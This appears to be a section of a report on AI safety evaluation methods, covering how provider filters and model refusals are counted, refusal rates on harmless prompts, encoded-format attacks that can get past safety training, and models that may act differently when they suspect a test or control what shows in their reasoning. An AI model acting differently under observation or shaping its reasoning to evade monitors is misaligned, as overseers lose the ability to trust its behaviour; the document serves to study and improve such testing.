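In a deployed system, an input filter can stop a request, the model can write a refusal, or an output filter can block the reply. Jordan counted these separately, using the stop reasons and error codes that providers return. The test used 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, most of them labelled harmless:

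| Model | Blocked by the provider's input filter or policy | Refused by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 794 | 790 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 146 | 1,029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash together | 57 | 2,272 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1,990 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1,599 |

Output filters acted only four times. For Opus 5, the input filter accounted for half of all refusals, and 517 of its 794 blocks were on prompts labelled harmless. Recording only the total would have made the model appear to refuse twice as often as it did.

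A model's refusal rate also depends on whether blocked prompts are counted in the total. Opus 5's 790 written refusals are 10.3% of all the prompts, but 11.5% of those that the filter let through. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting model refusals, provider blocks and requests that went ahead as shares of all attempts. Testers can learn how the model would have responded to blocked prompts only by running it without the filter.

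Filters can also distort tests of ability. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a provider's filter blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. Fable scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. If a comprehension check had counted blocked attempts as failures, the model would have seemed barely able to read the puzzles.

Testers who add their own filter to an open model can tell exactly which refusals come from the filter and which from the model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the filter return one fixed sentence and counted exact matches, so that filter blocks could not be mistaken for the model's refusals. When the filter received encoded requests, as a deployed filter would, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and produced 41–45% of all refusals. When it received the original, unencoded requests, it blocked 98 out of 100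 and produced 99% of all refusals. A deployed filter never receives the original text, so an evaluation that supplies it makes the filter look much better than it is.

### What do developers report?

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for both harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic ran these tests without its production filters, so the results describe the model's own behaviour. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of replies to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused none of the harmless requests. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 99.53% of replies to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests.

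These results pool all seven languages, none of which is rare. If each language had the same number of requests, an overall 94.67% could mean 97% in six languages and 81% in the seventh. Anthropic also counts any reply that doesn't help with the harm as harmless, so a reply that misunderstood the request would count in the model's favour. The card's section on harmful requests gives no separate results for encoded text.

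OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI built some of its tests of alignment generalization after training the model. Building tests after training is good practice because the developers can't have trained directly on them. The card also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

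Developers could make such results much more informative by publishing a table that shows, for each language and format, how often the model refused harmful requests, refused harmless ones and misunderstood requests. Governments are also interested in the methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), which included participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and other countries, aimed to improve evaluations across languages.

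### Do models recognize unusual formats as tests?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user, which would make its safety training seem to generalize better than it does. Rare formats could raise this suspicion, since few people use them for everyday questions. They could also make the model less cautious if it takes an enciphered request for a puzzle with no real consequences.

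OpenAI's card tracks "verbalized metagaming," in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. The card also advises reading the alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. But those findings don't show whether Base64 raises suspicion of a test more often than English does. When o1 decoded a harmful ROT13 request, its reasoning showed suspicion of an attack rather than a test.

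A tester could measure whether unusual formats make a model suspect a test by sending harmless questions in plain and rewritten form and counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test. Comparing formats people use, such as Arabizi, with invented ones would show whether it matters that a format is artificial. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and takes this as a weak sign that the model may be harder to monitor.

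### Keeping formats secret and publishing safely

Because developers can train on any published format, testers should keep some formats secret or generate new ones for each round. They can generate a nearly unlimited number from letter-substitution tables and language games with adjustable rules. But sending a secret format to a closed model reveals it to the developer, who may keep the conversation. Unless the developer agrees not to train on the data, each secret format is safe to use for only one round.

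Testers can still prove that they chose the formats in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that anyone can recompute once the list is public. If even one character of the list has changed, the code will almost certainly be different.

Other researchers can check most of an evaluation without seeing a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. Testers can publish the harmless requests in every format, the comprehension tests, the scoring code and the overall results, and describe the harmful requests only by category. Jordan plans to release the judged outcome of each trial and the analysis code, but withhold the raw replies to the harmful prompts.

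Even a table of outcomes can be dangerous if the requests come from a public benchmark. Anyone can reproduce a failure from a row that lists the request number, the format, the model and whether the response was usable for harm. Testers should remove the request numbers and the names of the most effective formats from the public version, and give the full records to the developer and to researchers who agree to keep them private. They should also give the developer time to fix serious failures before publishing the results.
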